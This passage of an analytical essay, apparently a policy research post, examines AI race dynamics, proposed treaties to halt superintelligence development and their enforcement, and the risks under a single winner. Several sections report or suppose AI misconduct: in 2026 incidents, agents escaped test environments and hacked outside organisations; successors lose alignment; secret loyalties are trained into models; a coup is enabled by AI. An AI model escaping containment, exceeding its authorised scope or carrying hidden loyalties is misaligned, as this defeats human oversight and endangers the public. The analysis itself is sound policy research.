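| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

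Disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other and, surprisingly, when they know more about each other's progress. If two teams know they are almost level, each can win by being slightly less careful than the other, so both keep cutting precautions until neither takes any. A team that doesn't know where it stands has less to gain from a small cut in safety.

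Information sometimes reduces the risk in this model. If skill varies from 0 to 1 and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56 percent when each knows only its own skill and 42 percent when both know everything. A wider spread of skill also makes the race safer, because the leader is more often far enough ahead to be careful. With two fully hostile teams that know everything, widening the range to between 0 and 4 reduces the risk from 42 percent to 23 percent.

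This is a problem for MAIM, under which governments are supposed to be open about their projects so that nobody attacks by mistake. Two close competitors could use that openness to work out exactly how much caution they would have to give up to keep up with each other. Inspectors might avoid the problem if they can check for dangerous activity without revealing how capable each project is.

The model assumes that caution always reduces a team's speed at a fixed rate, and that only one team can win. Both assumptions make the race look worse than it might be. Some safety work makes a product better, since customers don't want an AI that ignores instructions. In the model, losing teams also can't sabotage the leader.

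### When a larger catastrophe deters nobody

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race might not stop even if the possible disaster were very bad, because a catastrophe would hit the winner and the loser equally. Tan's model runs in continuous time and treats deployment as an irreversible investment, but a simpler version shows the main effect.

Suppose the first state to deploy AGI wins a prize worth 100 if the AI is safe, and the second gets nothing. There is a 20 percent chance that the AI is unsafe, in which case each state loses 1,000. Deploying first then has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120. Letting the rival deploy first has an expected value of −200. If neither deploys, both get zero, but a state that is sure its rival will deploy would rather deploy first.

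If the catastrophe causes a loss of 10,000 instead, deploying first is worth −1,920 and letting the rival go first is worth −2,000. The difference is still 80, because the catastrophe lowers both figures by the same amount. Tan calls the range of cases in which states deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region". It grows with the size of the catastrophe. In this example, it covers every prize up to 250 when the catastrophe causes a loss of 1,000, and up to 2,500 when the loss is 10,000.

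The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy whatever happens. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 1,000, the state does better by waiting when it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is below 60 percent. If the loss is 10,000, the state does better by waiting unless it puts that chance above 96 percent. The size of the catastrophe therefore matters a great deal whenever restraint by one side might lead to restraint by the other.

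This explains why Tan disagrees with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that states can keep to a stable agreement when the harm from misaligned AI outweighs the benefit of being first. Their model lets states choose whether to race, whereas Tan assumes that states are already racing and that each expects its rival to accelerate. Tan's assumption seems too strong for governments today but more realistic for companies, which have been releasing competing models within weeks of each other.

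The catastrophe also no longer cancels out of the comparison if one side is more careful. If the rival's AI has only a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, letting it go first has an expected value of −100, which is better than −120. Even a state that cared only about itself should then let the more careful rival win. In practice, each side is likely to think it is the more careful one.

Tan expects smaller disasters, often called warning shots, to have no effect, because they don't reduce what the winner would gain. But an accident that visibly frightened both governments might still help, by giving each more reason to think the other would wait.

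Tan proposes two remedies. One is to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm to both sides, which is twice the loss a selfish player would count. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, but Tan argues that developers can't know in advance whether a failure would be survivable, so liability could still deter them. This might work for companies under one government, but no court could enforce it against the United States or China.

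The other remedy is to share the prize. If each state in the example received half, a safe AI would be worth 50 to each of them no matter who built it, so neither would gain by deploying first. The commitment problem recurs here, because the winner would have to hand over half of the prize after gaining the power to keep it all. Tan also warns that inspections could slow a race during development but leave it unstable near the end, when one side might break out and finish alone. A sharing agreement would reduce the temptation to do so if both sides trusted it.

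### Is racing self-defeating?

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, people who want their country to race usually assume that AGI is feasible soon, that it gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who gets this advantage, and that someone else is racing or soon will be. On this view, the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. If both states hold back, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if they both held back than if they both raced.

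Supporters also have arguments for moving faster that don't depend on beating anyone. Earlier AGI would bring cures and economic growth sooner. Safety researchers may need advanced systems to study, and may eventually use AI to do much of their work, so a slower pace could delay safety research too. These are real benefits of faster progress, but they don't justify a government ignoring safety to finish first.

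Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify racing also make it self-defeating. If the winner could dominate everyone else, its rivals have a strong reason to attack before it wins. And if AI will be powerful enough to defeat a great power, it will also be powerful enough to defeat its makers if they lose control of it, which is more likely if they rush.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who counts only the benefits of winning. It doesn't prove that a state should hold back, because someone else may still build a dangerous AI. A government that thought its rival would certainly race, and would be no more careful than it would be, might reasonably prefer to build the AI itself despite the risk.

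Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but argue that no opponent is certain to race and that a country's own conduct affects what its opponents do. They also list several kinds of catastrophe that a race could cause, including war, loss of control of AI and deliberate misuse of AI. They define a catastrophe as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Because these dangers rest on different assumptions, someone who rejects one still has to consider the rest. If there were five independent risks of 5 percent each, the chance of at least one occurring would be 23 percent.

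If the dangers are large enough, the contest is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose they reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2 and the value of racing together from 2 to 1. Mutual restraint, still worth 3, is then better than racing alone. Each side should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. A government can build the trust this requires through inspections, or destroy it by announcing that it intends to win.

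Repeated dealings can encourage restraint even in the original prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states hold back until one of them races, after which both race for good. A state that breaks the agreement gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so holding back is worthwhile if each round has at least an even chance of being followed by another. A decisive advantage weakens this incentive, because a state that breaks the agreement and wins may never face another round. Nuclear arms control has been helped by each state's expectation that both will still be there in ten years. A state can't expect the same of an AI race if it believes the winner will gain a decisive advantage.

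### Do Washington and Beijing believe in a decisive prize?

These arguments all assume that governments think the winner could dominate the losers. If the rival in the first example expected to keep 0.35 instead of 0.05 after the leader's success, it would never choose an attack worth 0.25, even if it were certain that the leader would win. It might still spend heavily on AI, as countries do on other important industries.

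RAND's *Infinite Potential* suggests that this belief affects what people recommend. In the exercise, participants considered how the United States should respond if China might be the first to reach AGI. How seriously they took options that could help American AI but endanger stability depended on what they thought being first would bring. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity were more willing to act against China's progress. They also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether any first-mover advantage would last. The exercise suggests that two officials with the same intelligence report could recommend very different responses, though it can't show what a president would do.

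American leaders often talk as though there were such a prize. In 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In its AI plan of July 2025, the Trump administration called it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win the race. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the plan is misleading to treat AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor, because the United States and China aren't following the same path.

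Some of this language comes from people who profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used fear of China to argue for military contracts, export controls and lighter regulation. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on American innovation would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In January 2025, Wang, who would soon co-write the MAIM proposal, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement to tell President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Some advocates no doubt believe what they say, and a company's interest in a claim doesn't make it false. But officials in Washington and Beijing who often hear such claims may come to believe them.

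Washington's actions are less clear evidence. It restricts chip exports, and American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, but ordinary commercial rivalry could explain both. A government convinced that the first AGI would be decisive would probably close every gap in its export controls, guard the leading laboratories like weapons plants, and perhaps take them over. Anthropic, in an essay on AI leadership in 2028, was still urging policymakers to close loopholes that give Chinese companies access to American computing power. The government therefore appears to be doing less than its language implies.

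China's State Council set a goal in 2017 of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Chinese companies have since put much of their effort into cheap, widely used products. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article, points out that people have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times, and that China accounts for 54 percent of the world's industrial robot installations. It argues that AI has no single threshold beyond which one country gains a permanent advantage, and that the largest economic gains go to whoever spreads AI through the economy first. The article also puts the American lead at two to three months, shorter than the measured gaps of about five to seven months.

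The Chinese government would also be unlikely to let its companies publish so many of their best models if it expected a few months' lead to decide the future. However, a follower gives up less than a leader by publishing its models, and doing so helps Chinese companies win users and recruit researchers. Beijing might become more secretive if one of its companies took the lead.

China's priorities may also reflect its companies' limited resources. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers have taken a different direction because of both constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy. If a shortage of chips is the main reason, China might join a race for AGI as soon as it had enough of them. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say with confidence which reason matters more.

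Americans are likely to misread their rival too. Qian argues that Americans who worry about China often mistake its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. The success of the company DeepSeek surprised many of them so much that they now suspect a hidden Chinese advantage even when tests show American models ahead. A government that thinks this way could start racing against a project that was never close to success, or order an attack on it.

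The United States and China have at least agreed to hold regular discussions about AI, following a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Axios reported in September 2026 in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The United States also announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents, and the two sides planned another exchange by November. Washington called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

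An incident channel between the United States and China could prevent an attack based on a misunderstanding. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and damaged Chinese networks, American officials could explain what had happened before Beijing treated it as sabotage. The channel would help less with a deliberate bid for dominance, since a state making one would have reason to deny it. To reassure each other that they weren't making such a bid, the governments would need to agree on limits to their projects and ways to verify them. Verification would require far more access than either has offered so far.

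## How long could a halt last?

A halt that ends before people can build advanced AI safely only postpones the danger. The extra time may be valuable, but the race resumes when the halt ends, and more projects may be able to join because development has become cheaper.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose a treaty to halt dangerous AI development, for decades if necessary. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would delay that development by about six months. If the United States and China both paused but left everyone else free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

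In the version published in 2026, Scher and colleagues suggest that lifting the restrictions might be justified if alignment researchers had solved problems successfully for years and agreed on which methods work for superintelligence. Governments would also have strong controls on misuse and theft, and a single project under global monitoring would proceed with caution. Nobody can say in advance when all these conditions will be met. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

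A halt that may have to last for decades must be very reliable. If it has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, it has a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years and a 21 percent chance of lasting thirty. For a 90 percent chance of lasting thirty years, the yearly risk of failure has to stay below about 0.35 percent.

### Cheaper development

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing power. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, a system that takes 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train today will take about 1.7 × 10²¹ after ten years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about 200 years for the first training run and 30 hours for the second.

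The threefold figure comes from a study of models trained between 2012 and 2023. Several other estimates are close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three, which imply that the requirement halves every six to eight months, or falls about three- to fourfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a figure of 3.5 from the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, though the calculation depends on data from only two model families.

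Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on one scale and describe a model's capability, C, as

C = k log F + b

where F is the computation used in training, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They find that Δb is about 0.297 and k about 0.168, which gives a sixfold fall. But they could measure k in only three families of Meta's Llama models. One family implies a fourfold fall and another a twentyfold fall, and the full range runs from no fall at all to a fiftyfold one. If they look only at the models with the best methods at each date, the central estimate rises to nine.

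MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match an existing AI capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. This is the relevant rate for a rival trying to build something the leader already has. However, some newer models may have trained on material that resembles the tests, which would make them look more efficient than they are. The highest rate also can't last long, because after ten years at 60-fold a year, a system that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train would take fewer than a phone performs in a second.

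The table shows how soon the requirement would fall from 10²⁶ operations to two lower levels if each rate stayed constant. The slowest rate illustrates what a partly successful ban on research might achieve.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Years to reach 10²⁴ | Years to reach 10²² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11 | 23 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 5.1 |
| 16-fold | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60-fold | 1.1 | 2.2 |

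Most of the uncertainty is about how much of the gain comes from extra computing power and how much from better methods. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change an estimate almost tenfold. Much of the progress may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. If so, a ban on research would also have to cover data, including data that existing models can generate.

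### What a halt would slow down

The amount of computing that AI needs falls because people run experiments, and experiments need chips. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most past clever ideas would never have appeared if computing had stayed expensive, because researchers found them by trial and error and might not have tried if each experiment had cost twice as much. The commenter still expects limits on hardware to fail eventually.

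Some evidence suggests that small experiments yield less. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an estimated 22,000-fold gain in the efficiency of AI methods over ten years with the gain that the same improvements bring to small models. For models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, that gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from better chips over the same period. Most of the measured progress came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers without large computers might therefore miss the most useful discoveries. But 10¹⁶ operations is a hundred-millionth of the limit in MIRI's draft, so this is weak evidence of how much that limit would slow anyone down.

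A halt on chip production would also stop computing from getting cheaper. Suppose a system costs $100 million to train. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the same system would cost about $1,700 to train after ten years. If chips also became 32 times better value over the same period, it would cost about $53.

Limiting computing power but not research would slow AI progress without stopping it. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by about 0.55 points a year on their scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. If computing power were held fixed, better methods would still add about 0.3 points a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). By the central estimate, progress would slow by a little under half.

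A leader with a halting advantage also keeps its own researchers at work. They would continue to find methods that need less compute, and any that leaked would help a rival that still had chips. A halt that exempts the leader is therefore likely to fail sooner than one that applies to everyone.

### What the monitors would have to cover

MIRI's draft applies to all countries, including the two that would run it. The United States and China would form an executive council, each with a veto, and a technical body would do the daily work. The main limits are on the number of operations in a training run:

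| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it on site, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| Further training of a model built before the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would have covered it. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit by the middle of 2025. People have copies of many of these, and no treaty could recall them, so the draft restricts further training.

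Within 120 days, each country would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility and provide a register of them, updated at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²² operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10²⁴, so the limits on chips and computation would be consistent at first. But if the computation needed for a dangerous system kept falling threefold a year, the safe size of an undeclared group would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues point out that inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they doubt is possible and think would be wrong anyway.

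Large data centres are much easier to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden group of 1,000 H100s could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about 12 days. It would need a little over three years to reach 10²⁶, so even a medium-sized secret site would be dangerous if it escaped notice for long enough.

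New chips are easier to track because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. Under the treaty, monitors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making such chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally get no AI chips.

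Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips were doing. They could measure power use, install cameras and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also connect the chips with slow cables, since training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one (inference). If they still couldn't tell what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

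Inference is harder to police than training. As of August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no clear evidence that running existing models could do much to advance AI research, so they focused on training. If AI has since begun to speed up its own development, as Amodei says, inspectors may have to check what each running model is being used for, which would mean reading the private work of many companies and governments.

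### Limiting research

The draft bans or controls work on more efficient training, training spread over many small sites, and better AI chips. Governments would interview researchers, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, a manageable number. But millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and a few of them working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be very hard to notice.

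A single discovery could also sharply reduce the computation a rival project needs, leaving the monitors' limits too high. The transformer alone reduced the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the usual pace. Monitors would have time to lower their limits if the requirement fell slowly, but they might not if it fell suddenly, particularly if the discoverers kept their method secret.

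### Enforcement and withdrawal

A country that suspected another of running a secret project could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to give access within 24 hours. But the council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this: it lets each country rely on its own spies and satellites, and it promises whistleblowers protection and asylum.

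Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, a state could sabotage or bomb the equipment, and the other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. A member might find this promise hard to keep if its own equipment were attacked.

Any member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb despite pressure. A major power could similarly refuse to hand over its chips, and the other members would then have to decide whether to start a war.

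Keeping the chips makes such a breakout faster, because a country that seized its own data centres could begin a banned training run almost at once. If members had instead destroyed all AI chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, and they rely on monitoring and the threat of force to make up for the shorter warning.

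They believe the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, though they concede that the political will doesn't exist. The technical claim is plausible for large projects that use present methods, but much less certain after ten years of even slow improvement. A leader that imposed a halt alone would need most of the same information, from people who would have more reason to hide it.

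### Pressure from within

A leader that has stopped its rivals may still keep developing AI itself. Its government or shareholders may want the medicines and economic growth that stronger AI could bring, and its security officials may want better AI to find hidden projects. The possibility of a hidden project also gives the leader a reason to build sooner. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

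Suppose that a more advanced AI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if the leader builds it now, and an 18 percent risk after another year of safety research. During that year, a hidden project has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe first. Waiting then carries a total risk of about 20.5 percent, so the leader does slightly better by building now. If the chance of a hidden project causing a catastrophe were only 1 percent, the total risk of waiting would be about 18.8 percent, and waiting would be better. The case for waiting weakens if safety research slows down or hidden projects become more likely, and cheaper development makes them more likely every year.

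A long halt also has to survive elections. Thirty years is seven or eight American presidential terms. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987 for an unlimited period, but the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of breaking it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. That is a good record for nuclear weapons, but a single exception could be enough to end a halt on superintelligence.

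Members of a coalition may disagree even if none of them leaves. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. If computing needs fell quickly, the United States and China would repeatedly have to agree on new limits. Either could refuse because it distrusted the evidence or because its own companies had more to lose.

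A halt on training does little to stop an insider from copying a finished model. If the leader has continued its own research, the stolen model may be far better than anything the rivals had when the halt began. The leader can reduce this risk by giving fewer people access to its systems, but then fewer people can object if it decides to break its own rules.

One participant in the debate over pivotal acts argues that an AI that removed every rival project might gain little time, because the leader would have its own reasons to hurry, or "internal time pressure". In one scenario, the UN Security Council authorises an AI that permanently shuts down all unauthorised projects and ensures that designers always get the AI they intend. Voters must then choose the goal for a more powerful successor, and internal time pressure forces them to choose quickly. They have several good proposals and one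 with a flaw that someone might have noticed with more time. If the flawed proposal wins, the successor gently persuades people over a few dozen generations to let humanity die out.

The scenario assumes the internal pressure without showing that it would arise. A Security Council that had eliminated all competition might be willing to wait. But the scenario does show that removing rivals does not necessarily gain time, even when the AI works exactly as its makers intend. It also suggests a partial remedy: working out, before anyone imposes a halt, what goals an advanced AI should have.

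### Could a halt be permanent?

Most of these weaknesses come from people. Leaders die, their successors want different things, and officials reinterpret old rules or ignore them. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could free an institution from these limits. The institution could store a detailed account of its goals digitally and preserve it perfectly, because computers can compare copies and correct errors. AI systems that understood the goals could carry them out, and if a system's behaviour drifted, the institution could restore it from an earlier copy.

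"AGI and Lock-in" concludes that an AGI-based institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and possibly trillions. To be safe from outside attack, it would need the backing of most of the world's economic and military power when it started. A halt could be one of its goals, and no election or change of leader would weaken its commitment.

Copying can make information last. If each of five copies has an independent 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted before the next check, the chance that a majority are corrupted is about 1 in 100,000. But copies don't protect against a mistake they all share. If the original goals contain an error, the institution will preserve it just as reliably.

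Goals also need interpretation. A rule written for today's chips might not cover a computer grown from living cells, and somebody would have to decide whether it should. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman could reply that an AI that understood the founders' intentions well could extend the rule as they would have wanted. That works when the founders would have agreed about the new case. But American and Chinese founders might have accepted the same wording for different reasons, and even a perfect record of their intentions would preserve that disagreement.

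The greatest difficulty in ending the acute risk period is that an institution that could make the halt permanent would need AI that reliably does what its founders intend, and the halt is meant to give people time to learn how to build such AI. A leader couldn't safely use AGI for this purpose until it had solved much of that problem. In the meantime, it might use narrower systems to monitor data centres and examine shipping records, with human inspectors acting on the results. Those systems would make the halt more reliable, but it could still end if the people involved quarrelled or changed their minds.

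### The first project as a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how an institution powerful enough to enforce a halt might arise without anyone planning it. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whose instructions it follows, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If an intelligence explosion then quickly turned the AGI into superintelligence, the board would control a system far more capable than anything else in the world. The board might use it to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from developing superintelligence. Unless others intervened quickly, the project would be a world government in practice.

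How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement continues, and how little the project needs from outsiders. Forethought doesn't claim to know any of these. In its note, which is unfinished, it also allows that competitors may soon catch up, or that current governments may cope without much trouble.

Of a company, a national project and a coalition of governments, a company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government can take it over. No higher authority can take over a national project, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking parts unless they received copies of the AI. A coalition would be harder to resist, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer powerful opponents outside, but it would also have more members who might quarrel.

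To guard against this, the note recommends giving each member a fixed share of the votes, with large countries getting more than small ones. If votes depended on population, a country could win control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. But over a long period fixed shares could become badly out of date, and a member that had grown much larger might no longer accept them. The note also recommends giving countries outside the project major benefits and credible promises that it would respect their sovereignty, so that they have less reason to attack or steal the AI.

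Forethought also wants the first arrangement to be temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate it after a set number of years, as the members of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. People could then design a better government with the help of advanced AI. Renegotiation would be easier to guarantee if several governments could each block the use of the AI after the deadline, because a single board in control of the AI could ignore the date.

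## Would the world be safer under the winner than in the race?

A halt could last for decades and still leave people worse off if the project that imposed it was more dangerous than its rivals would have been. Anyone who favours a halt therefore has to compare the risk of letting every project continue with the risk of letting one project win.

### The case for stopping rivals

Suppose five projects are each about to build a powerful AI system, and each has a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 23 percent. A leader that stopped the other four would reduce this to its own 5 percent. With 20 projects the total would be 64 percent, so stopping rivals reduces the risk more when there are more of them.

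Stopping rival projects would not reduce the risk if all five projects had the same weakness, such as a flawed training method, because they would fail or succeed together. The risk would be 5 percent whether one project continued or all five did. AI companies hire each other's researchers and copy each other's methods, so the total risk from all five in this example would probably be between 5 and 23 percent.

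Even a low yearly risk also builds up: 0.5 percent a year comes to about 39 percent over a century.

Bostrom made a more general case for strong prevention in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but nobody knew this before physicists worked it out. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from metal, glass and an electric current, cities might not have survived.

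Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone opposes, and countries can't reliably solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that a few would use almost any weapon. The remedies are policing good enough to stop nearly everyone who might use a devastating technology, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing cameras and microphones that AI systems monitor. He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, and he acknowledges that such a system could serve a tyrant.

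A project with a halting advantage could provide much of this prevention, at least against dangerous AI. But the hypothesis supports strong prevention regardless of who provides it, and countries could also set it up by agreement. It also gives little reason to feel safe under a single ruler who keeps developing new technologies, since one of those could devastate civilization too.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions whether humanity is passing through a "time of perils" and will be much safer afterwards, as such arguments often assume. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he shows that the very large benefits people expect from getting through this period depend on the risk falling very low and staying there. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent in every century, humanity will survive another four centuries on average, and removing all of this century's risk would raise that only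 to five. If the risk instead fell to 1 percent a century from next century onwards, removing this century's risk would raise the average from 80 centuries to 100.

A halt on AI would leave the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which together might easily exceed 1 percent a century. Those who believe in a time of perils need some reason to expect these risks to fall as well. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a model that Aschenbrenner published in 2020, in which a society becomes able to build doomsday technologies before it is rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Faster growth can therefore shorten the dangerous period, even if it raises the risk for a while. This argument applies to dangers that money can reduce, but it is less reassuring if richer societies also invent dangerous technologies more quickly.

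Thorstad's objection weakens the claim that a halt would secure an enormous future. A halt could still be worthwhile, because preventing a catastrophe this century would save the people alive now.

### Would the winner control its AI?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe war, loss of control and concentrated power as successive barriers a state would have to get past to win a race to superintelligence. They argue that anyone who expects AI to be militarily decisive should think loss of control more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. A decisive AI would have to defeat every other advanced AI system of its time as well as every army. Its abilities would probably have to grow extremely fast to get that far ahead. Methods of control that worked on earlier versions might then fail, and developers would have little time to find new ones.

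Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith to explain why haste makes this worse. Developers can safely handle AI up to a certain level of ability. Safety research raises that level, while other research raises the ability of the systems they build. Development is safe only while the systems stay below the level developers can handle, so a project must be able to stop when the margin gets too small, which is hard in a race. If racing doubles a project's speed, it also halves the time the project has to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

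Winning could remove the pressure of the race, because once the leader had stopped its rivals, it could pause for as long as its safety researchers needed. But a system weak enough to be safe may be too weak to stop the rivals, so the leader might have to take its greatest risk just before stopping them, when it had the least time to be careful.

By then, AI systems may be training their own successors. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August 2026 that a company that let this happen would most likely lose control. Each generation would have to pass on its makers' intentions to the next, and he doesn't think the present generation is aligned. Even if each handover had a 98 percent chance of success, ten in a row would have only an 82 percent chance. He said others put the risk of losing control nearer 10 percent, which he also finds frightening.

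Events in 2026 suggest that developers do not fully control even current systems. AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked outside organisations, which neither company had intended. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These failures were limited, and OpenAI's decision shows that a developer can still find a fault and hold a model back. A far more capable system might hide the fault or act before anyone could stop it. The incidents make it hard to assume that a winner would keep control of its system, though they don't prove that it would lose control.

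### Who would control the winner?

If the AI obeyed perfectly, the danger would come from the people giving it orders. Katzke and Futerman point out that whoever controlled an AI able to defeat foreign armies would have a similar advantage over the rest of their own country.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who want to seize power normally need many helpers, who can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not storm the Russian parliament. AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove this protection.

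In one route, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him or her. In another, a company's chief executive, or an employee with enough access, trains a secret loyalty into systems that the army and the government later adopt. If those systems then helped to train their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. A group could also gain an advantage by keeping the best AI to itself. It could use thousands of expert systems to plan a takeover, break into military networks or design weapons, while its opponents had nothing comparable.

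The takeover might look like a traditional military coup, with robots in place of troops. A private group might build its own weapons until it could defeat the state's forces. An elected leader might instead use AI to gradually weaken courts, elections and the press, with no moment when the public could see that a coup had begun.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train their systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. They also want outside auditors to look for secret loyalties, and strong security to stop insiders from tampering with models. They say companies should tell several independent bodies what their systems can do and how the companies use them, and give those bodies access to the same capabilities. Armed forces could also use systems from different developers, so that one secret loyalty would not give someone control of the whole military.

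Most of these safeguards would help, but they are hardest to apply in the kind of project that is likely to win. Few outsiders can inspect a secret national project, and a winner that has stopped its rivals may have no other developer to buy from. Katzke and Futerman add that the public would have no say in how a rushed, secret project used its power, even in a democracy. Foreigners would have even less protection, because a lawful government could dominate other countries without staging a coup at home.

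### Comparing the totals

Suppose a project's attempt to win has a 10 percent chance of causing a war. If there is no war, the project has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its AI, and if it keeps control, there is a 10 percent chance of lasting tyranny. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.9 cubed, or 73 percent. The attempt therefore has a 27 percent chance of ending badly, which is higher than the 23 percent for the five competing projects.

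All of these numbers are illustrative, and the result is easy to reverse:

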